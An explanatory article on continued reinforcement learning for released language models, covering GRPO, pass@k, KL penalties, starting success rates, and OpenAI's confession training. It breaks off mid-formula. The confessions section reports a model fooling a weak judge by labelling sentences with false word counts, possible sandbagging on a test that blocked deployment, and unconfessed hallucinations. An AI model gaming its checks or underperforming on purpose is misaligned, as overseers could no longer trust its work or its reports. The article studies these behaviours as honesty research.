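# Continued reinforcement learning on released post-trained language models, compared with training capabilities from scratch

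## What a released post-trained model is, and how reinforcement learning continues from it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Companies and research institutes train these models in stages, and many publish the resulting file of weights, or checkpoint, which anyone can download, run and train further. In continued reinforcement learning (continued RL), someone takes a model that its developer has finished training, has it respond to prompts, scores the responses, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is usually to change one behaviour, such as how often the model admits an error. The alternative is to start from a model with less training or none, which generally costs more. The better starting point depends on what the finished model can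 already do, which in turn depends on how its developer trained it.

### From raw text to a finished model

Few developers document every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token on a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and code. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses 100 billion selected tokens, with a large share of maths, code and question answering, and some instructions and worked reasoning. A short further stage trains the model on long documents so that it can take in more text at once. The result is a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by continuing with more questions, because many web documents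 list one question after another.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, about 2.25 million of them for the 32B "Think" version, many written by other reasoning models. The next stage is preference training, here by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two responses to the same prompt relative to the worse. The Olmo team built 200,000 such pairs by having a strong model write one response and a very weak model write the other. The last stage is RL on roughly 105,000 prompts. For maths, code and precise instructions, a program checks the response and returns the reward, which is called "RL with verifiable rewards". For open-ended chat, another language model judges the response, so not all the rewards in this stage are verifiable. *Practical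 Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste and verifiable rewards as teaching judgment.

The scores of the 32B Think model move unevenly along the way:

| Checkpoint | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| After DPO | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
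| After RL (Olmo 3) | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| After a longer RL run (Olmo 3.1) | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 |

The bottom row is the most literal example of continued RL, because the team resumed the same RL run after releasing Olmo 3 and extended it from 750 steps to 2,300. Scores for maths and instruction following improved a good deal, but the chat score fell by five points.

Other developers arrange the stages differently, so models called "post-trained" can have quite different training histories. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model trained with RL before DPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using SFT and RL to train a separate expert for each domain, then training a single model to learn from all the experts.

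### Which checkpoints exist, and why people reuse them

Outside researchers can start only from the checkpoints a developer publishes. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoint from the end of every stage and many from in between. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released six checkpoints for their 16-billion-parameter model, and the developers of Apertus released five for their 8-billion-parameter one. More often, developers release only a base model and a finished model. DeepSeek did this for V4-Flash, and the same is true of Qwen3 8B, one of the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares before and after post-training. Qwen3 32B has no public base model. Models that companies offer only through a paid interface also leave researchers no base model to compare with, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

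*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) calls Apriel-1.5 "Apriel-Base", although Apriel-1.5 is a released model that its developer had already trained, without RL or preference optimization. "Base" here means only the model the new run started from. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer term for this, so that "base model" can keep its meaning of a model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

Cost is the obvious reason to reuse a checkpoint. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. The team puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The extra RL for Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same price, a twelfth as much. Most continued RL is far smaller than that. Cost also affects what researchers study. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found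 that 36.1% of the papers it surveyed dealt with post-trained models or their adaptation and 13.3% with pretraining, and that the pretraining studies reported significantly more GPUs.

A finished model also follows instructions from the first step of the new run, and it tends to format its answers so that a checking program can read them. The drawback is that its developer has already made many of the design choices. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation with only the weights cannot rebuild the model with a different data mix, pretraining objective or architecture.

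### Three things people mean by "from scratch"

In the strict sense, training from scratch means pretraining a new model whose weights begin as random numbers. Liu and colleagues did this with 7.1 trillion tokens. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) pretrained a tiny model, with 107 million parameters, on an artificial world of facts before applying RL, which gives the experimenter control over all of the model's training data.

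People also use "from scratch" for RL run directly on a base model, with no SFT in between. Olmo 3 has such a branch, "RL-Zero", which follows DeepSeek's earlier R1-Zero. Only the post-training starts from scratch, because the base model has already been trained on trillions of tokens. Olmo's mid-training data also included instructions and reasoning traces.

Finally, saying that RL taught a model a skill from scratch can mean that the starting checkpoint lacked that skill. This claim concerns the skill, so it can be true or false of a run from any checkpoint, finished or unfinished. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, stress that language models are unusual in this respect. Classical RL often starts with a randomly initialised network that has to find good behaviour by chance, whereas RL on a language model draws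 on strong prior knowledge.

### Whether the starting checkpoint has a skill

A single response settles little, because the model samples its words at random and may succeed on the next try. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. To estimate it they draw n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

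$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a maths problem and two are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator above, showed that substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives results that are consistently too low. Here, the observed rate of 0.25 gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ = 0.68. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. That estimator does not have this bias, but *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for trusting it: the responses must be independent draws from the model, and n must be reasonably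 large relative to k. Eight draws are enough for this example, but a real measurement should use more.

Pass@k helps define two terms. A narrow behaviour is a specific way of acting that the starting checkpoint already produces at least sometimes, such as choosing a particular tool. A new capability is success on tasks that the starting checkpoint does not solve within any practical number of attempts. These are the two ends of a range. The second definition is limited to a practical number of attempts because a language model gives almost every string some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any answer.

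Clay and colleagues report two cases from the middle of the range. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before this training, learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned to do so. At those starting rates, about 25% and 4% of groups of eight responses, respectively, contain at least one success. The two models also differ in size and training, so the results don't establish a minimum starting rate for learning, and that minimum would presumably change with a larger sampling budget.

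### One step of GRPO

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. Older methods train a second network to predict how well a response will score. GRPO omits that network and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Take the eight responses again. The current model samples them, and a checker scores them: 1 for each of the two correct ones and 0 for each of the six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives the response's advantage, which is +0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training then nudges the weights in the direction

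$$\frac{1}{8}\Big[\,0.75\sum_{\text{2 correct}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)\;-\;0.25\sum_{\text{6 wrong}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $o_i$ after prompt $x$. The correct responses become more likely and the wrong ones less so, with total weights that balance (2 × 0.75 against 6 × 0.25). A real step does this for many prompts at once, and the sampling takes most of the computing: for the 32B Olmo model, 20 machines generated responses while 8 did the training.

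*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts GRPO, which also trains the model away from failed responses, with a simpler method that only imitates successful ones. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, so the model needs to succeed at least occasionally. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full.

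The standard objective has three more parts. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

where G is the group size. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to response i, divided by the probability it had under the copy of the model that wrote the responses. Many implementations compute this ratio token by token. The advantage is now $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$, with $r_i$ for the reward of response i, and $\bar r$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

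Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages in each group. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division increases advantages more when most of a group's responses are correct or most are incorrect. It doubles them when four of eight responses are correct and triples them when only one is. Ettinger and colleagues leave the division out because it gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

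Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. At the first update, $\rho$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. The ratio drifts from 1 when trainers take several updates from the same batch or sample from a slightly stale copy of the model, as they often do. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a correct response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, as does a wrong response once its probability has fallen by 20%. The Olmo team set the upper limit slightly farther from 1 than the lower limit, to allow larger increases.

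The optional last term penalises distance from a frozen reference model, normally the starting checkpoint, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Research teams differ on whether to use it. Clay and colleagues treat the penalty as a guard against reward hacking (high scores without the intended behaviour) and degraded language, while Ettinger and colleagues dropped it and saw no instability.

### KL divergence, in both directions

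The distance in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when p and q agree everywhere and otherwise positive. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q changes the result.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The starting checkpoint gives the right one with probability 0.25 and the wrong one with probability 0.75, and RL changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. Reverse KL, the direction used in GRPO's penalty, puts the trained model first and equals 0.95 log(0.95/0.25) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.75), or about 1.13 using natural logarithms. Forward KL puts the starting checkpoint first and equals 0.25 log(0.25/0.95) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.05), or about 1.70.

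If training removes the wrong answer altogether, reverse KL rises only to log 4, about 1.39, while forward KL becomes infinite because the trained model gives zero probability to an answer the starting checkpoint often produced. So GRPO's penalty stays fairly small when a model drops some of its old answers, but grows steeply when the model favours answers that the starting checkpoint hardly ever produced.

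Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate the penalty from the tokens the model has sampled. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula, $\hat\rho-\log\hat\rho-1$, where $\hat\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This estimate is never negative, and its average over tokens drawn from the current model is the reverse KL.

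The penalty is computed on tokens from responses to the training prompts, so it measures change only on those prompts. If they are all maths problems, it doesn't directly measure changes in the model's French. A large divergence also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, as the two-answer example shows. Loss of ability therefore needs separate tests. A large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. There is no agreed cutoff for "large", but Olmo 3.1's five-point drop in chat score would be an ordinary regression by most standards. When Clay and colleagues used SFT to plant their film quotation in a model, they made 80% of the training examples other quotations to guard against catastrophic forgetting. RL often causes less forgetting than SFT, but not always.

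## How a reward changes what the model already does

GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all fail or all succeed, so a run depends on how often the starting checkpoint produces groups with both failures and successes. A trainer can estimate this frequency before the run.

### The chance that a group contains a signal

Let p be the chance that one response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, with 0 for any other response. In a group of G independent responses, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all of them succeed with probability $p^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is what remains:

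$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

For G = 8 and p = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.058 − 0.00007, or about 94%. At p = 0.01 it falls to about 8%, and at p = 0.0001 to 0.08%, which is one group in 1,250. When p is small, the result is close to G times p, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer gives about a tenth as many useful groups. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model gets right 99% of the time gives as few useful groups as one it gets right 1% of the time.

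The calculation has to use each prompt's own p. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 60% of the time and never solves the other half. The average p is 0.3, but only 49% of groups are mixed, because the prompts it never solves never produce a mixed group. Real prompt sets are uneven like this. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of eight and found that 45.8% of groups were mixed on maths problems and 37.2% on logic puzzles.

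Within a mixed group, the first success matters most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the standard GRPO update for a prompt equals the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That multiplier is 0.33 with one success in eight and only 0.50 with four. When all of a group's rewards are equal, a KL penalty, if the objective includes one, still pulls the model back towards the reference model, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out.

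### How many successful groups a run needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, looked for the number of successes a reinforcement learning run needs before the model starts to improve. They trained tiny models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, but after two failures on a usually reliable lock, switching tools is more likely to work. Because the team wrote all the games, they could control how often a model had seen a player switch in time.

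Before each RL run, they computed the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win:

$$D=\sum_i r\,\big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big].$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem i does this, N is the group size, and r is how many times the run presents each problem. The count leaves out groups that are mixed only because the key jammed in some attempts, since training on those groups reinforces use of the key. Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when D was 10, half when D was 35, and nine in ten when D was 80.

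The count explains some otherwise odd results. With the total number of attempts fixed at 102,400, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, because larger groups meant fewer groups. When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times the budget. Runs that didn't learn it kept rewarding the key, which reduced the small probability the model had given to the switch by between a quarter and a half.

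Success on one prompt can help with another. The models faced nine such obstacles, and most runs learned to switch on all nine or on none. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore improve on a prompt with p = 0 if other prompts in the run reward the same skill. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, though. Lower learning rates alone raised it two- or threefold, and nobody has measured it for a model of ordinary size.

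### What the KL penalty allows

Sampling is one limit on how far a behaviour can rise. The optional KL penalty is another, and it would apply even if the model could sample forever. For a single prompt, penalised RL looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting checkpoint and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, and setting the result to zero gives

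$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0,$$

and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The new probability of a response is its old probability times a factor that depends only on the reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of two responses with the same reward therefore stays the same. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

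With β = 0.2 and a 0/1 reward, the factor for a success is $e^5$, or about 148. A behaviour that starts at 1% gets a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, against 0.99 for everything else, so it ends at 1.48/2.47, or about 60%. One that starts at one in a million gets a weight of 0.000148 and ends near 0.015%.

| Starting rate | Mixed groups of eight | Rate at the optimum, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 98% |
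| 1% | 8% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.015% |

A β of 0.2 is a fairly strong penalty. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mention 0.04 as a common value, and Ellison and colleagues used 0.001. At 0.04 the factor is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and even the one-in-a-million behaviour would end above 99.99%. A real run would still not reach that level, because only one in 125,000 groups of eight would contain a success. So when the penalty is weak or absent, sampling prevents the behaviour from becoming common.

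The formula also assumes that the trainer uses the raw reward, while standard GRPO divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated that with this division, training multiplies the odds of success by roughly $\exp\!\big(1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})\big)$, where p is the current success rate. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is at least about 22,000, so this version of GRPO amplifies successes far more than the table suggests. A success rate of exactly zero stays at zero under either formula. Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, on grade-school maths. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely moved on sampled questions where it had started at zero. The theory leaves out clipping and treats each prompt separately, so it can't account for spillover like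 that seen in the key-and-hammer games.

### Changing the starting rate on purpose

If the starting rate matters this much, changing it should change the result of otherwise identical RL. Clay and colleagues tested this with their film quotation. They used SFT to make some copies of a model more likely to produce the quotation, and trained other copies against it until it almost disappeared. They then ran the same all-or-nothing RL on each copy and measured how often the quotation appeared in 10,000 responses before and after.

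| Model | Suppressed | Unmodified | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

Every copy that started at zero also ended at zero, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four models. Its raised copy reached 100%, so the larger size did not help when there was no initial success to reinforce.

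Partial credit helped some of the models that started low. When the reward measured how closely a response matched the quotation letter by letter, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. The difference was bigger on a competition maths problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 3.9% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised that to 10.2%, while one that also gave credit for five intermediate steps, as judged by a larger model, raised it to 92.2%.

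Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the starting model. Their results support this for rare behaviours but not for absent ones. Even with partial credit, neither Qwen3-8B nor any suppressed copy ever produced the quotation. On the maths problem, the suppressed copy never gave the right answer. Its average reward was about 0.6, which is what the scheme gave for completing all five steps without the right answer. The scheme was also built around a single problem with a known solution, which few trainers will have for a whole dataset.

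The maths problem is also a reason not to rely on the starting rate alone. At 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight would contain at least one success, slightly more than for Qwen2-7B and its quotation. Yet of these two runs, only the maths run stalled under a right-or-wrong reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report a similar result in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a graph-search task that their model initially never solved. Denser rewards, incentives for diverse responses and better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm.

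### Having the parts without the whole

Easier problems help because the model can already do parts of the task. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring both those parts and the whole task. "Full-solution support" is pass@k on the complete task, at the largest practical k. "Atomic primitive coverage" is the model's success rate on the component skills, each tested alone with the correct intermediate state supplied. A problem's coverage score is the success rate on its weakest component, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail.

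Qu uses the two measurements to distinguish three regimes. When both are high, RL can make the model's existing successes more frequent (amplification). When the model has the components but almost never combines them, the problem is composition-limited, and RL may need easier problems, intermediate rewards or worked examples. When components are missing as well, the problem is acquisition-limited, and the model first needs more supervised training, or mid-training, on those skills. A model that solves the task but fails the component tests fits none of the three regimes. Qu treats this as a reason to check the tests, because the model may be using a different method or a shortcut.

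To test this, Qu used three small models and two operations on five-digit strings. Rotation moves the first digit to the end, and the other operation adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The test problems chained two to four operations and used both kinds. Qu trained some checkpoints on rotation only, some on both operations, and some on both plus 100 or 300 examples of chained operations. Qu then ran the same GRPO procedure on each, with three random seeds. The table gives success rates for single responses to 150 held-out problems, before and after RL.

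| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, then 300 chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning both operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly on its own. Two of them still gained nothing from RL because they never produced a complete chain for the checker to reward. A hundred worked examples were enough for RL to start improving them.

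Gemma was the exception. It had solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

The second row of the table makes the component measurement look less useful. After 300 chains, those checkpoints still failed almost every isolated test of adding three, yet they sometimes added three correctly inside a chain, and RL improved them. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show component scores predicting anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. Component scores may be more useful for choosing a remedy after a model has failed the whole task.

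### How the number of rewards grows

The experiments so far show rare behaviours needing more attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how many more in a simplified model, counting each call to the checker as one reward query. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives the correct response a probability of α, and the aim is to raise this to 1 − ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a variant of policy-gradient RL needs about

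$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

reward queries. With a target of 95%, the bracket comes to 120 if the starting probability is 1%, and to about a million if it is one in a million.

The proof assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that the model is a linear autoregressive model, in which the network's internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only a final linear layer. It also assumes a margin γ, which means that some setting of that layer scores every correct next token at least γ above the alternatives when the earlier tokens are correct. Real tasks usually accept many different responses, and training changes the whole network, so the formula can't give a budget for an actual run.

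The worst case is a prompt on which the checkpoint does no better than random guessing. With k possible tokens and a response N tokens long, the number of queries can then grow like $k^N$, which is $10^{20}$ for ten possible tokens and a length of 20. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no other method using the same outcome rewards can do substantially better in the worst case. A reward that checks every token reduces the growth to about N times k, or 200 here, because the model can find the correct tokens one by one. In their simulation with 128-token responses, prompts that started with a success probability below $10^{-12}$ stayed near zero through 4,000 steps with outcome rewards but improved with token-by-token rewards. The token-level checker in the simulation was always right, which would be hard to achieve in practice.

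### Deciding before training whether a behaviour is within reach

Sampling from the starting checkpoint costs little compared with a training run, and it gives a reasonable forecast. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends pass@k at large k for choosing which of several SFT checkpoints to continue from. A practical check might go like this:

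1. Write the checker and run it on responses from the starting checkpoint, using the prompts, instructions and sampling temperature planned for training. Held-out prompts alone can mislead, as they did with Gemma. Read some of the successes to make sure they show the intended behaviour and not a lucky guess.

2. Sample enough to detect a rare behaviour. Sixty-four responses to each of 200 prompts make 12,800. If none succeeds, the average rate is probably below 3/12,800, or about 0.02%, which is low but not zero.

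3. Estimate p for each prompt and add up the chances of a mixed group over the whole run. A run of 100 steps with 64 prompts per step has 6,400 groups. With groups of eight, a uniform rate of 1% gives about 490 mixed groups, 0.01% gives about five, and one in a million gives 0.05.

4. Treat hundreds of expected groups as a good reason to try ordinary RL, and a number in the tens as a gamble that calls for several seeds. The key-and-hammer result is the only basis for putting the line there, and it comes from very small models. More prompts, repeated prompts or smaller groups on the same budget can all raise the count.

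5. If the count is close to zero, find out how much of the task the model can do. Qu suggests supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the model finishes it. If it often does, easier prompts, partial credit or a few hundred worked examples may produce the first successes. If it fails even with most of the solution in front of it, more RL on the same prompts is unlikely to help.

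6. Look for an existing RL-trained version of the same checkpoint. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the gains of one such version predicted which problems a new run would improve, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for two starting models. The success rate of a larger model managed 0.38 and 0.22.

If a run stalls, continuing it is usually better than starting again. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one long run succeeded for nine of ten seeds, but when they used the same budget for eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded for only three of the ten.

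## Teaching a finished model one narrow behaviour

A model can start to show a behaviour more often for several reasons. After RL trains a model to admit its mistakes, it may simply admit to mistakes more often, including ones it never made. It may have got better at using knowledge it already had to choose when to admit one. Or it may have become better at finding its mistakes, which would be a gain in skill.

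The simplest explanation for a rise in admitted mistakes is that the model now admits to mistakes more often, whether or not it made them. Counting false admissions helps to test this, because they would rise too. It's harder to tell whether training made the model better at finding mistakes or better at choosing when to use a skill it already had. That usually requires testing the starting checkpoint directly, such as by asking it to check its answer and seeing whether it can find the mistake. Published studies don't always include these checks.

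### Confessing to broken instructions

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for training a model to report its own failures. They started from a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a post-trained reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists what its answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties.

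The answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score affects only the confession. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the team asked for confessions in only some training episodes.

The rewards for the answer and the confession have to stay separate. Suppose a cheated answer earns one point and a confession that the judge accepts earns another. If the model lost the first point by admitting the cheat, an honest confession would leave it with one point. A denial would leave it with one point plus some chance of a second for fooling the judge, so lying would earn more on average. When the rewards are separate, a model that confesses honestly keeps both points. Conversely, if a good confession could raise the reward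 for the answer, the model might learn to cheat to have something easy to confess.

The judge of the confession can make mistakes as well. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an honest confession should usually still get more reward than a false one. In its example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of faking a solution successfully, so faking gets more reward on average. If a false confession also fools its judge half the time, an honest one gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy if the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

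The OpenAI team tested this argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer of the violations as training went on. But the model confessed to more and more of its failures, eventually nearly all of them, even with the same judge scoring the confessions. Barak and colleagues don't give the confession rate for a model trained against this judge without the confession reward, so some of the rise could have another cause.

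GPT-5 Thinking already confessed to much of its bad behaviour before this training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had behaved well, its confessions before training were mostly right, because it either said it had complied or didn't mention the bad behaviour. Training made little difference in these cases, which is evidence against the idea that the model just learned to confess more. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely before training to discuss the behaviour and say it was unsure whether it had happened, and more likely after training to name a specific objective and say that its answer had failed to meet it.

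OpenAI's headline figure for the trained model is that, averaged over its tests, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of responses. This is a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. A model that misbehaved in only 4.4% of responses and never confessed would get the same figure. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a more useful breakdown for five tests of hallucination (stating invented facts):

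| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1) and confessed falsely in about 21% of the responses that contained none. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, but even if all the missing responses were unconfessed hallucinations, the model would still have confessed to 84% of its hallucinations.

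In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the trained model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In one test, a high score would prevent the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to sandbag (deliberately underperform). Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers without explaining why. Confessions also follow a fixed structure, so they may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

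The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that if developers used confessions to train away bad behaviour, they would select for dishonest models as well as honest, well-behaved ones.

The effect on ordinary ability is less clear. OpenAI trained a control model in the same way without confessions, but its announcement doesn't compare the two on ordinary tasks. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* presents unchanged performance as what the method should achieve, not a measured result. The confession rate also doesn't measure whether the model bluffs less in its ordinary answers.

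The evidence makes indiscriminate confessing unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the trained model is more willing to admit failure or checks its work more thoroughly. One test would be to have the untrained model number every word before it confesses. If its confessions then matched the trained model's, training would mostly have taught the model to check its work. Barak and colleagues raise another possible test, which is to have the model confess on behalf of an answer that a different model wrote.

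### Asking useful questions and knowing when to stop

A confession is about an answer the judge can already see. Judging a question is harder, because its value depends on what the other person would say next. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, got round this by using 2,000 recorded conversations between pharmacists and customers, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They cut each conversation at every turn, and had a language model read the rest and list the facts that the pharmacist went on to collect. The model in training saw only the part before the cut, and had to ask a question or stop. Its reward was

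$$R = R_s\,(1+\beta R_a)+\Omega.$$

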